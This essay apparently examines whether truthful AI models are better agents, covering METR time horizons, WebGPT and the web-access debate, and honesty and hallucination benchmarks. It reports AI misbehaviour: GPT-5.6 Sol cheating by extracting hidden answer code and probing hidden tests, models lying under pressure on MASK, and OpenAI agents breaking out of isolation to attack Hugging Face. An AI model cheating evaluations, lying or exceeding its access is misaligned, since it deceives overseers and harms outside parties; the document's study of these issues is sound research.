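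Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, though, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80% horizon at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would suggest.

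Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and for every model the rate appeared to fall as the task went on. It fell even faster for people, who may be better at recovering from mistakes. The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. Under a constant rate, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so Ord now regards the length of that horizon as deeply uncertain.

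But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task and a 10% chance for another kind. Over equal numbers of both kinds, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 81% of the time with the first kind and 1% with the second, an average of 41%. If all tasks were equally hard, a constant failure rate would give 25%. The failure rate therefore seems to drop after the first hour, although it is constant for each kind of task.

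Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule it out, however precisely METR measures them. They can't even rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. In the example, both happen 41% of the time. If two successes in a row are more common than that, the failure rate is probably rising during the task. Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models in METR's older data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the newer data, the pattern disappears for the leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people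 doing. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm. Even a rising rate wouldn't prove that earlier errors cause later ones, because difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time people need.

### How long are the horizons now?

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It estimates the human times for the rest. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Someone who already knows the project would probably need less time than METR's professionals, who start each task with little context.

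The horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the best models now solve nearly all of METR's tasks, and too few of those tasks are very long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

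Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

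| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The difference between them also complicates any comparison with truthfulness, because a model needs an accurate picture of its surroundings to find the hidden tests. A more accurate picture could therefore raise or lower its measured horizon, depending on how METR scores the model's use of those tests.

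METR has since broadened its evaluations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

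Horizons on real work may be much shorter than METR's figures suggest. A November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of research tasks that agents can complete at those companies. The essay reports that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR chose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, but real tasks are often vague and hard to score.

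### How many failures come from false beliefs?

All mistakes count the same in the formula, but truer beliefs can prevent only some of them. In the running-total experiment, the models had all the knowledge they needed and still failed, which shows that slips alone can ruin a long task. Mittal found another kind of slip that knowing more about the world would not have prevented. In 21% of runs, the model produced output that the software could not read as a valid action.

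Slips and false beliefs are hard to separate, though. A model that adds wrongly at turn 10 has a false belief about the total from turn 11 onwards. In the case of the misplaced website, a command did not do what the agent expected, and the agent formed a false belief because it didn't check. Anyone who classifies failures has to decide whether to count the first mistake or the false belief that resulted from it.

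In its original study of time horizons, METR classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 was more likely to repeat an action that had already failed. Agents still struggled with tasks that gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out relevant information. Failures on these tasks are the most likely to involve false beliefs, but those beliefs would be about the task at hand, which a quiz does not test.

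Repeated runs can roughly separate lasting gaps from random slips. A model that firmly believes something false that a task depends on should fail that task every time, while one that fails because of random slips should sometimes succeed. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, across all of METR's data, a model's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

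So for GPT-5 at this length, removing random slips would help with only about a third of the tasks. Truer beliefs have more room to help with the third it always fails, but that share is only a rough upper limit on how many tasks they could fix. A model will also fail every time if it lacks a skill, always plans badly, or has a false belief about how to do the task rather than about the world.

Three of the studies changed what the agent could see of its own past work, which comes closer to testing beliefs directly. When Mittal's model saw only a shortened history, each doubling of the number of steps cut its odds of success by about half, compared with about 36% when it saw the full history. Losing track of earlier work seems to have made long tasks harder. But when Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad for recording important observations, none of the ten models did better on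 long tasks and six did worse, perhaps because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space. And when Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the history of models that did not reason before answering, the models made fewer mistakes because they no longer saw their old ones. A record of past work seems to help an agent when it contains facts the agent needs and to hurt when it contains errors the agent will copy.

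## Does research on truthful AI end up building agents?

A model that only answers questions can sometimes look up a fact it lacks, just as an agent can. OpenAI tried this in December 2021 with WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. OpenAI wanted the model to say fewer false things, but to do this it had to teach the model to act by issuing one command at a time. WebGPT is therefore an early test of the idea that truthfulness and agentic capability rise together because the same training improves both.

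### How WebGPT worked

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a text-only web browser for a language model. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the part of the page it was looking at and a few other details. It replied with a single command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps. After at most 100 commands, it stopped browsing and wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

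GPT-3 couldn't do this at first because it hadn't been trained on the format of the commands. It was therefore first trained to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, and a second model, the reward model, was trained to predict which answer they would prefer. The quoted passages made the judging easier, since checking whether a source supports a claim takes less work than researching the claim from scratch.

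OpenAI used the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, WebGPT was trained on tasks with the browser and received more reward for answers that the reward model scored highly. In rejection sampling, WebGPT answered each question up to 64 times and OpenAI kept the answer with the highest score. People preferred the rejection sampling answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, against 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little, so the best version of WebGPT used only imitation and rejection sampling.

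Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of that model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT models of every size beat GPT-3 on both measures, though the comparison is slightly uneven because people judged WebGPT's answers and an automated system judged GPT-3's.

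WebGPT's answers became truer because it learned to search. It took its facts from web pages, so it didn't need to hold truer beliefs beforehand. Nakano and colleagues attribute its TruthfulQA results to a preference for reliable sources, which both Bing's filtering and their own instructions encouraged.

But WebGPT's browsing skill was narrow, since it could read and quote pages but couldn't fill in a form. Nakano and colleagues tested its answers, not whether it had improved at other long tasks. Writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in its score than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. During reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore followed each full attempt with 15 extra rounds of answer-writing without browsing.

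Nakano and colleagues also described how this kind of training could go wrong. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If it had ever done this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably have made it more likely to do it again. They considered the risk very low, because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, and was far from capable enough to get around those limits. But OpenAI's announcement warned that the risks of web access during training "increase with model capability". Nakano and colleagues wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models access to the web, even in training.

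### The argument over web access

Jacob Hilton, who led the project, defended this line of research in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He saw it as practice for aligning much stronger AI, which means making it do what people intend. Truthfulness poses some of the same problems on a smaller scale. Even rare failures matter, and training a model to win people's approval eventually stops working because they often can't tell whether a complicated claim is true.

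Hilton also replied to the worry that such research would encourage others to let models act in the outside world, which he called "AI unboxing". He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would add much safety, and these would greatly hinder research. He added that experiments with weak models would reveal risky behaviour while the potential harm was small, and give developers practice in assessing it. But he thought developers should be careful before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

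Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in a discussion there. He objected to training AI in a setting that strongly rewards agency and where many actions have permanent effects, though he didn't think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself. He expected WebGPT's main effect to be that others would copy it. He also thought mild restrictions could help by making it harder for a model to learn to manipulate people or form a good picture of the outside world, which implies that a better world model can itself be dangerous.

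Habryka described WebGPT as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet. OpenAI did train some versions that way, but not the best one. That one used rejection sampling, which meant browsing the live web 64 times for each question, so the difference may not have reassured him.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that web access adds little risk compared with making models smarter. He had a stake in the project, since Nakano and colleagues credit him and Beth Barnes with suggesting it. He thought that most of the risk comes from models that optimise in ways people don't understand, or that only appear to share their developers' aims, and that a model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would probably be dangerous without it. He therefore preferred less intelligent models with more freedom to act to more intelligent models with less freedom. He also thought that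 if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat its reward, people would learn a lot from the failure and it would do almost no harm.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about how much WebGPT contributed to the risk from OpenAI's activities. Christiano said he would see things very differently if it accounted for more than 0.1% of that risk. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting estimate, because the project took up 4% to 5% of OpenAI's research staff and probably made the company better at reinforcement learning in general. Christiano conceded that an impressive demonstration might draw more people into the field, and that this could make publishing WebGPT harmful on balance, though he didn't think it did.

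If truer beliefs make models more capable, though, Christiano's argument is less reassuring about truthfulness research, because that research would add to the intelligence he considers the main danger, even if the model never uses the web.

### When browsing agents became products

Habryka was right about where the field was heading. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which let a single model look up an answer and then act on it. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a combination of deep research, which searches the web in many steps and writes reports, and Operator, which carries out tasks in a remote browser. The agent also has a command line and can connect to a user's files.

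This system can buy things and send emails, so it is the kind that Hilton had urged developers to think carefully about. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before completing such actions. In tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure that OpenAI considers an underestimate, and it always asked before a financial transaction. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model led the field in browsing and computer use.

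It is much less clear that WebGPT caused any of this. Later work on tool-using agents, such as *AvaTaR* (2024), cites WebGPT, but a citation is weak evidence of influence. Researchers had been using imitation and reinforcement learning to control web browsers since at least 2017, for tasks other than answering questions. About six months before WebGPT, Facebook's AI researchers published a chatbot that could use a search engine, though it only received documents and couldn't click on links. Agents that can use the web are valuable enough that companies would probably have built them anyway, so truthfulness research may have sped up their development only a little.

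In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. This supports Hilton and Christiano's view that a capable model can do harm despite limits on its access, but it doesn't show that limits are useless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports strict new controls on training and evaluation after the incident. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards further for Astra, monitored all the model's tool use, and paused any work that didn't meet the new rules.

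Christiano had expected early failures to teach people a lot while doing little harm. OpenAI did learn from this one, but some of the harm fell on an outside company. The attack came from a test of hacking skill, so it is evidence about the danger of capable agents but provides little evidence about whether truthfulness research produces them.

### Does searching make newer models more truthful?

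The ChatGPT agent system card compares the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on two tests, with both able to browse. SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for facts about people. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, but the last column below uses the definition from *AA-Omniscience*.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly |
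|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, ChatGPT agent | 91.4% | 7.9% | 92% |
| SimpleQA, o3 with browsing | 95.4% | 4.6% | 100% |
| PersonQA, ChatGPT agent | 94.3% | 4.3% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 with browsing | 96.6% | 2.4% | 71% |

OpenAI notes that o3 scored better with browsing than without it. As with WebGPT, searching can make a model's answers more accurate even if its stored knowledge is no better. But neither model often admitted ignorance when it failed to find the right answer, and o3 almost never did on SimpleQA.

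ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI built to act as well as to research, had lower accuracy than o3 and gave more wrong answers on both tests. If the same training always improved both skills, the agent would more likely have done better than o3. OpenAI partly explains the SimpleQA result by saying that the agent's more thorough research sometimes exposed flaws in the grading, such as errors in Wikipedia. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because both models were already good at browsing and OpenAI doesn't report how their training differed in this respect.

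A newer example is GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. In May, The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and said the model was better at deciding when to search the web.

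These figures come from OpenAI's own tests and don't separate better searching from better knowledge. Still, to decide well when to search, a model has to detect its own uncertainty and act on it. The agent tidying the server faced much the same decision when it chose between deleting a folder and asking a human. Training a chat model to search at the right moments could therefore train a skill that agents need, even if its developers only want better answers.

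### Truthfulness without acting

A model can also become more truthful by saying less. When Nakano and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model a particular prompt, it answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions. TruthfulQA counts this reply as truthful but uninformative.

Searching gave WebGPT more chances to be right, but also more chances to repeat something false that it had found. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with an ordinary prompt answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. With the other prompt it declined to comment, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, GPT-3 declined to comment with either prompt. WebGPT, which almost always tried to answer, responded that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

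Truthfulness research doesn't have to build agents. Abstaining requires no tools or sequence of actions. A developer can fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" to the kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which would make it more like Model B in the quiz. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback without web access, and the resulting models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 did. Hilton noted in his reply to the unboxing worry that other approaches to truthful AI involve less interaction with the outside world.

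A model that often abstains is less useful, whereas browsing can make a model both more truthful and more useful. Under Hilton's definition, a truthful language model had to compete with the best systems of its time. He hoped for an assistant that would attempt any reasonable task it could do through a text interface without real-world side effects. Such an assistant is already an agent in most respects, because Hilton wanted it to be useful as well as truthful. Companies have a similar reason to prefer browsing, since people are unlikely to pay for a model that keeps declining to answer.

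### Should researchers work on honesty instead?

To address this problem, Hendrycks and Woodside recommend working on honesty rather than accuracy. They want large-scale safety research to advance general capabilities as little as possible, and they regard optimising accuracy as optimising general capability. Honesty research would include finding ways to detect when a model's statements don't match its internal representations. Its main purpose would be to prevent a model from hiding its plans until nobody can stop it. Hendrycks and Woodside see little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and suspect that lying may become a more workable strategy for more capable models. If so, honesty needs deliberate work, whereas accuracy will probably improve anyway.

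This argument fits WebGPT only in part. OpenAI set out to make answers more accurate and ended up with a model that could use a browser, but the model gained that skill from practice with the browser, not from becoming more accurate. The argument is also too broad in equating accuracy with general capability, which is reasonable for wide knowledge and good reasoning but not for trivia such as football results.

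Honesty research can also make models more capable as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, and that developers might then use this knowledge to improve the model. They suggest that researchers could reduce this risk by studying the model's concept of truth instead of querying what it knows.

They also list the objection that selecting models for both power and honesty might favour models that seek power without knowing it. If an operator asked such a model about its intentions, it would sincerely say they were harmless. It would be honest but not "undeluded", as Evans and colleagues use the term. Asking a model about its plans therefore helps only if it has accurate beliefs about itself.

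One reply to Hendrycks and Woodside is that honesty alone can't deal with two other dangers. The first is misinformation. An honest model that believes a false rumour will repeat it, so a model meant to counter propaganda must also be accurate.

The second is poor supervision of other AI systems. Some alignment proposals use AI to help people check AI, for example by having two models debate a claim in front of a human judge. An honest checker will still approve unsafe code if it believes the code is safe. The reply accepts that honesty research carries less risk of improving capability, and suggests that work on supervision should mostly make do with the accuracy models already have, pursuing better fact-checking if other areas of AI advance quickly. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on whether developers can build an accurate checker that isn't also a capable agent, which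 is the aim of proposals such as Scientist AI.

Hilton suggests aiming to eliminate negligent falsehoods, a narrower target than truthfulness as a whole. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have known this. For example, if a model's training texts disagree about the date of a treaty and the model states a wrong date with full confidence, the falsehood is negligent, because the model could have expressed uncertainty without learning anything new about the treaty. If every text gave the same wrong date, repeating it would be a failure of knowledge.

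Under the tentative standard Hilton proposed, 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to get a negligent falsehood out of it within ten exchanges.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice because someone has to judge what a model could have known. So Hilton was willing to count falsehoods that were only plausibly negligent, and to accept some work on capabilities if it didn't become the main focus. He defended WebGPT's use of retrieval partly because the quoted sources gave people a better way to check its answers.

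Pursuing even this narrower target could improve agents. To avoid negligent falsehoods, a model has to tell which of its beliefs are reliable, and that ability also helped the agent on the server. A model that learns when to hedge in conversation might also learn when to ask before deleting a folder, which would make it more capable and less likely to cause an accident.

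## Are more truthful models also better agents?

If truthfulness and agentic capability go together, models that say fewer false things should also complete more tasks. All three explanations of the link predict this, so finding it wouldn't show which one is right. But if general capability drives both, agentic skill should correlate more strongly with accuracy than with honesty or the hallucination rate.

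### How closely truthfulness follows general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. The share was this high because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

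They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. This rank correlation is 100% if the orders are the same, −100% if they are reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated. For calibration, they used accuracy in place of the capabilities score. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

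| Test | What a good score requires | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% with capability |
| Brier score | Being right, with suitable confidence | 95.5% with accuracy |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches how often the model is right | 20.1% with accuracy |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% with capability |

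TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 83.1% with the computation used in training. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so Ren and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA mostly measures capability. The comparison slightly overstates this, because a score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than any single test. Still, a developer could have raised its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model.

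The two calibration measures give such different results because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always reports 100%. The first model is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, which is worse than the overconfident second model's 0.05. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is 0 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

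The components of truthfulness were related to capability in different ways. More capable chat models probably knew more, but they were also more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred. Calibration was almost unrelated to capability.

None of the 12 capability benchmarks tested agents, so these results don't show whether more truthful models complete more tasks. The correlations with general capability aren't enough to work this out either. If general capability had a correlation of 0.8 with agentic skill and 0.81 with TruthfulQA scores, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and agentic skill could still be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.

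Epoch AI ran a similar analysis in late 2025 that did include agentic tests. It also found one large component that looked like general capability. A second, smaller component separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Agentic skill therefore seems to be partly separate from general capability, and a benchmark that correlates with one does not necessarily correlate with the other.

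### Larger models know more but may lie more

TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether a model believes its false answers. The MASK benchmark tests this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. For example, a prompt might ask for a press statement that would look better with a false poverty figure.

Ren and colleagues established a model's belief for MASK by asking it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. A second language model then identified the claim in each reply. The first model counted as lying if its claim under pressure contradicted its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief contradicted the facts. On a sample of 150 examples, this automated process agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

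Most of the models lied often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score. In this group, models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs but also to contradict them more often.

The negative correlation may partly reflect how MASK scores honesty. The score is the share of examples in which a model does not lie, so a model with no consistent belief about a fact is counted as honest. For example, if a small model has a belief in half of the examples and lies in half of those, it lies in 25% of all examples. If a large model has a belief in 90% of the examples and lies in 40% of those, it lies in 36% of all examples. The small model gets the better honesty score even though it lies more often when it has a belief.

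Among newer models, honesty seems to correlate positively with capability. Scores on MASK correlate at 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and at 0.47 with LiveBench, a broad test of skills such as reasoning and coding. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is only 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.50. All three correlations are higher without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for such a capable model.

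These correlations rest on fewer than 30 models each and a single test of honesty. They also compare honesty with test scores instead of training computation, which could explain part of the change. Developers may also have got better at training for honesty while making models more capable. More capable models may recognise an artificial scenario and behave well because of it. The test also leaves little room to measure further improvement, since Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning avoided lying in 95% of the examples. None of the three capability tests involves the long tasks that agents do, so even a reliable correlation would not show whether more truthful models are better agents.

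### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience measures what a model knows separately from how often it guesses. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asked 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The models had no tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%. But their hallucination rates, the share of the questions they didn't get right that they answered wrongly, were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly but had the best score, 4.8 out of 100, on the index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Those two figures imply a hallucination rate of about 49%.

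Among the models whose size is public, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was only 26%. The developer seemed to matter a lot. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on the index to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's high rankings mainly to accuracy.

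Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google made its model much more truthful without giving it much more knowledge, at least of the kind the benchmark tests. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with an index of 13 because it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. That implies an accuracy of about 53% and a hallucination rate of about 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 55% according to Artificial Analysis, but an index of 33, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%.

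Jackson and colleagues also compared scores on AA-Omniscience with scores on Artificial Analysis' general capability index, and concluded that a high general score does not reliably predict factual reliability. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. These examples rule out a perfect correlation but not a moderate one. Only two of the ten tests in the general index at that time, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, involved agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about agentic skill.

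Jackson and colleagues suggest that both kinds of truthfulness could help an agent. A model that doesn't know what an acronym means may search for the wrong thing, and one that can't tell when it is ignorant may skip a necessary search or run an unnecessary one. They consider models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku promising for work with tools, because a model that recognises its ignorance can look the answer up. But they tested the models without tools, so this is still a prediction.

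### Current models on a test of agents

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks in areas such as software, system administration and security, and uses automated tests to check their work. The table shows Terminal-Bench and AA-Omniscience results for seven models released in 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% or less | 4% | Outside the top three (4.0) |
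| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 65.2%, second place (4.0) |
| Command A+ | 66% or less | 14% | Outside the top three (4.0) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% or less | under 60% | Outside the top three (4.0) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | Outside the top three (4.0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 60% or more | 83.1%, second place (2.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 86% | 83.4%, first place (2.1) |

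The first five rows combine results from two Artificial Analysis tests, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version with 3,000 questions, and *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The last two rows use older versions of both tests, so their figures are comparable with each other but not with the rest. The approximate figures are calculated from the index. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so it must have answered 22% (68 − 46) of the questions wrongly, which is about 69% of the 32% it didn't get right.

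Gemini 4 Carbon fits the hypothesis well, with a low hallucination rate and second place on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, and Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, both finished outside the top three. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 67.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra came third with 64.1%.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest exception. When it didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time rather than declining to answer, yet it led Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for version 2.1. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 was well within the margin of error, and each model ran in its own developer's agent software. When both used the same software, Fable 5 scored slightly higher, 80.4% to 78.2%. GPT-5.5 was still one of the best agents of its time at this kind of work, despite its very high hallucination rate.

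The ranking was different for office work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results from GDPval-AA v2, in which agents produce work such as documents and spreadsheets, and AI judges compare this work in pairs. Fable 5 had a rating of 1,818, against 1,531 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 84% of the time.

The difference may arise because a mistake at a command line often produces an error message, whereas a false figure in a business report stays there unless the agent checks it. Truthfulness might matter more where agents get little feedback, which would fit METR's observation that agents struggle most with such tasks. But Fable 5 may just write better reports, and two models are far too few to tell.

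A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and rarely guesses. When GPT-6 Astra led AA-Omniscience in September, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This means the model abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Such a model says very few false things, but there is no reason to expect it to finish a difficult task.

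### When truthfulness is part of the agentic score

A composite index can make truthfulness and agentic skill look more closely related than they are. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives tests that involve agents about 60% of the weight in version 5.0.1 of its general index. Another 15% goes to AA-Omniscience, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is about 58 percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, and this difference alone adds 2.9 points to Gemini's index score. A correlation between the hallucination rate and the index would therefore be partly circular.

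The same problem can arise within a single test. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of agents doing legal work, which gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule is sensible for lawyers, who can't use a brief that cites an invented case. But more truthful models will probably score higher because of this rule, so a high score doesn't show whether truthfulness helped the agent plan its work or only kept the document from being rejected.

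Terminal-Bench avoids this problem because it checks only whether the task was completed, so it is a better test of the hypothesis.

### GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's releases in early 2025 allow a closer comparison, because one company built all the models and ran the same tests on them. GPT-4.5, released in February, was OpenAI's largest model at the time. Much of its improvement came from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models it had trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering and to use tools.

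The table combines OpenAI's results on PersonQA, its test of facts about people, with its results on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software.

| Model | Accuracy on PersonQA | Wrong answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 86% | 38% |
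| o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% | 49% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% | 68% |

GPT-4.5 answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o and gave far fewer wrong answers, but it fixed only slightly more bugs. OpenAI's system card reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models and rated the risk from the model's autonomy as low. If truer beliefs of any kind made a model a much better agent, GPT-4.5 should have improved more. But facts about people are unlikely to help a model fix software, so the result is evidence against only the broadest form of the hypothesis.

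Whether GPT-4.5 hallucinated more or less than GPT-4o depends on the measure. OpenAI counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, and GPT-4.5 hallucinated much less by that definition. It hallucinated more by the definition in AA-Omniscience, because it almost never abstained when it didn't have the right answer.

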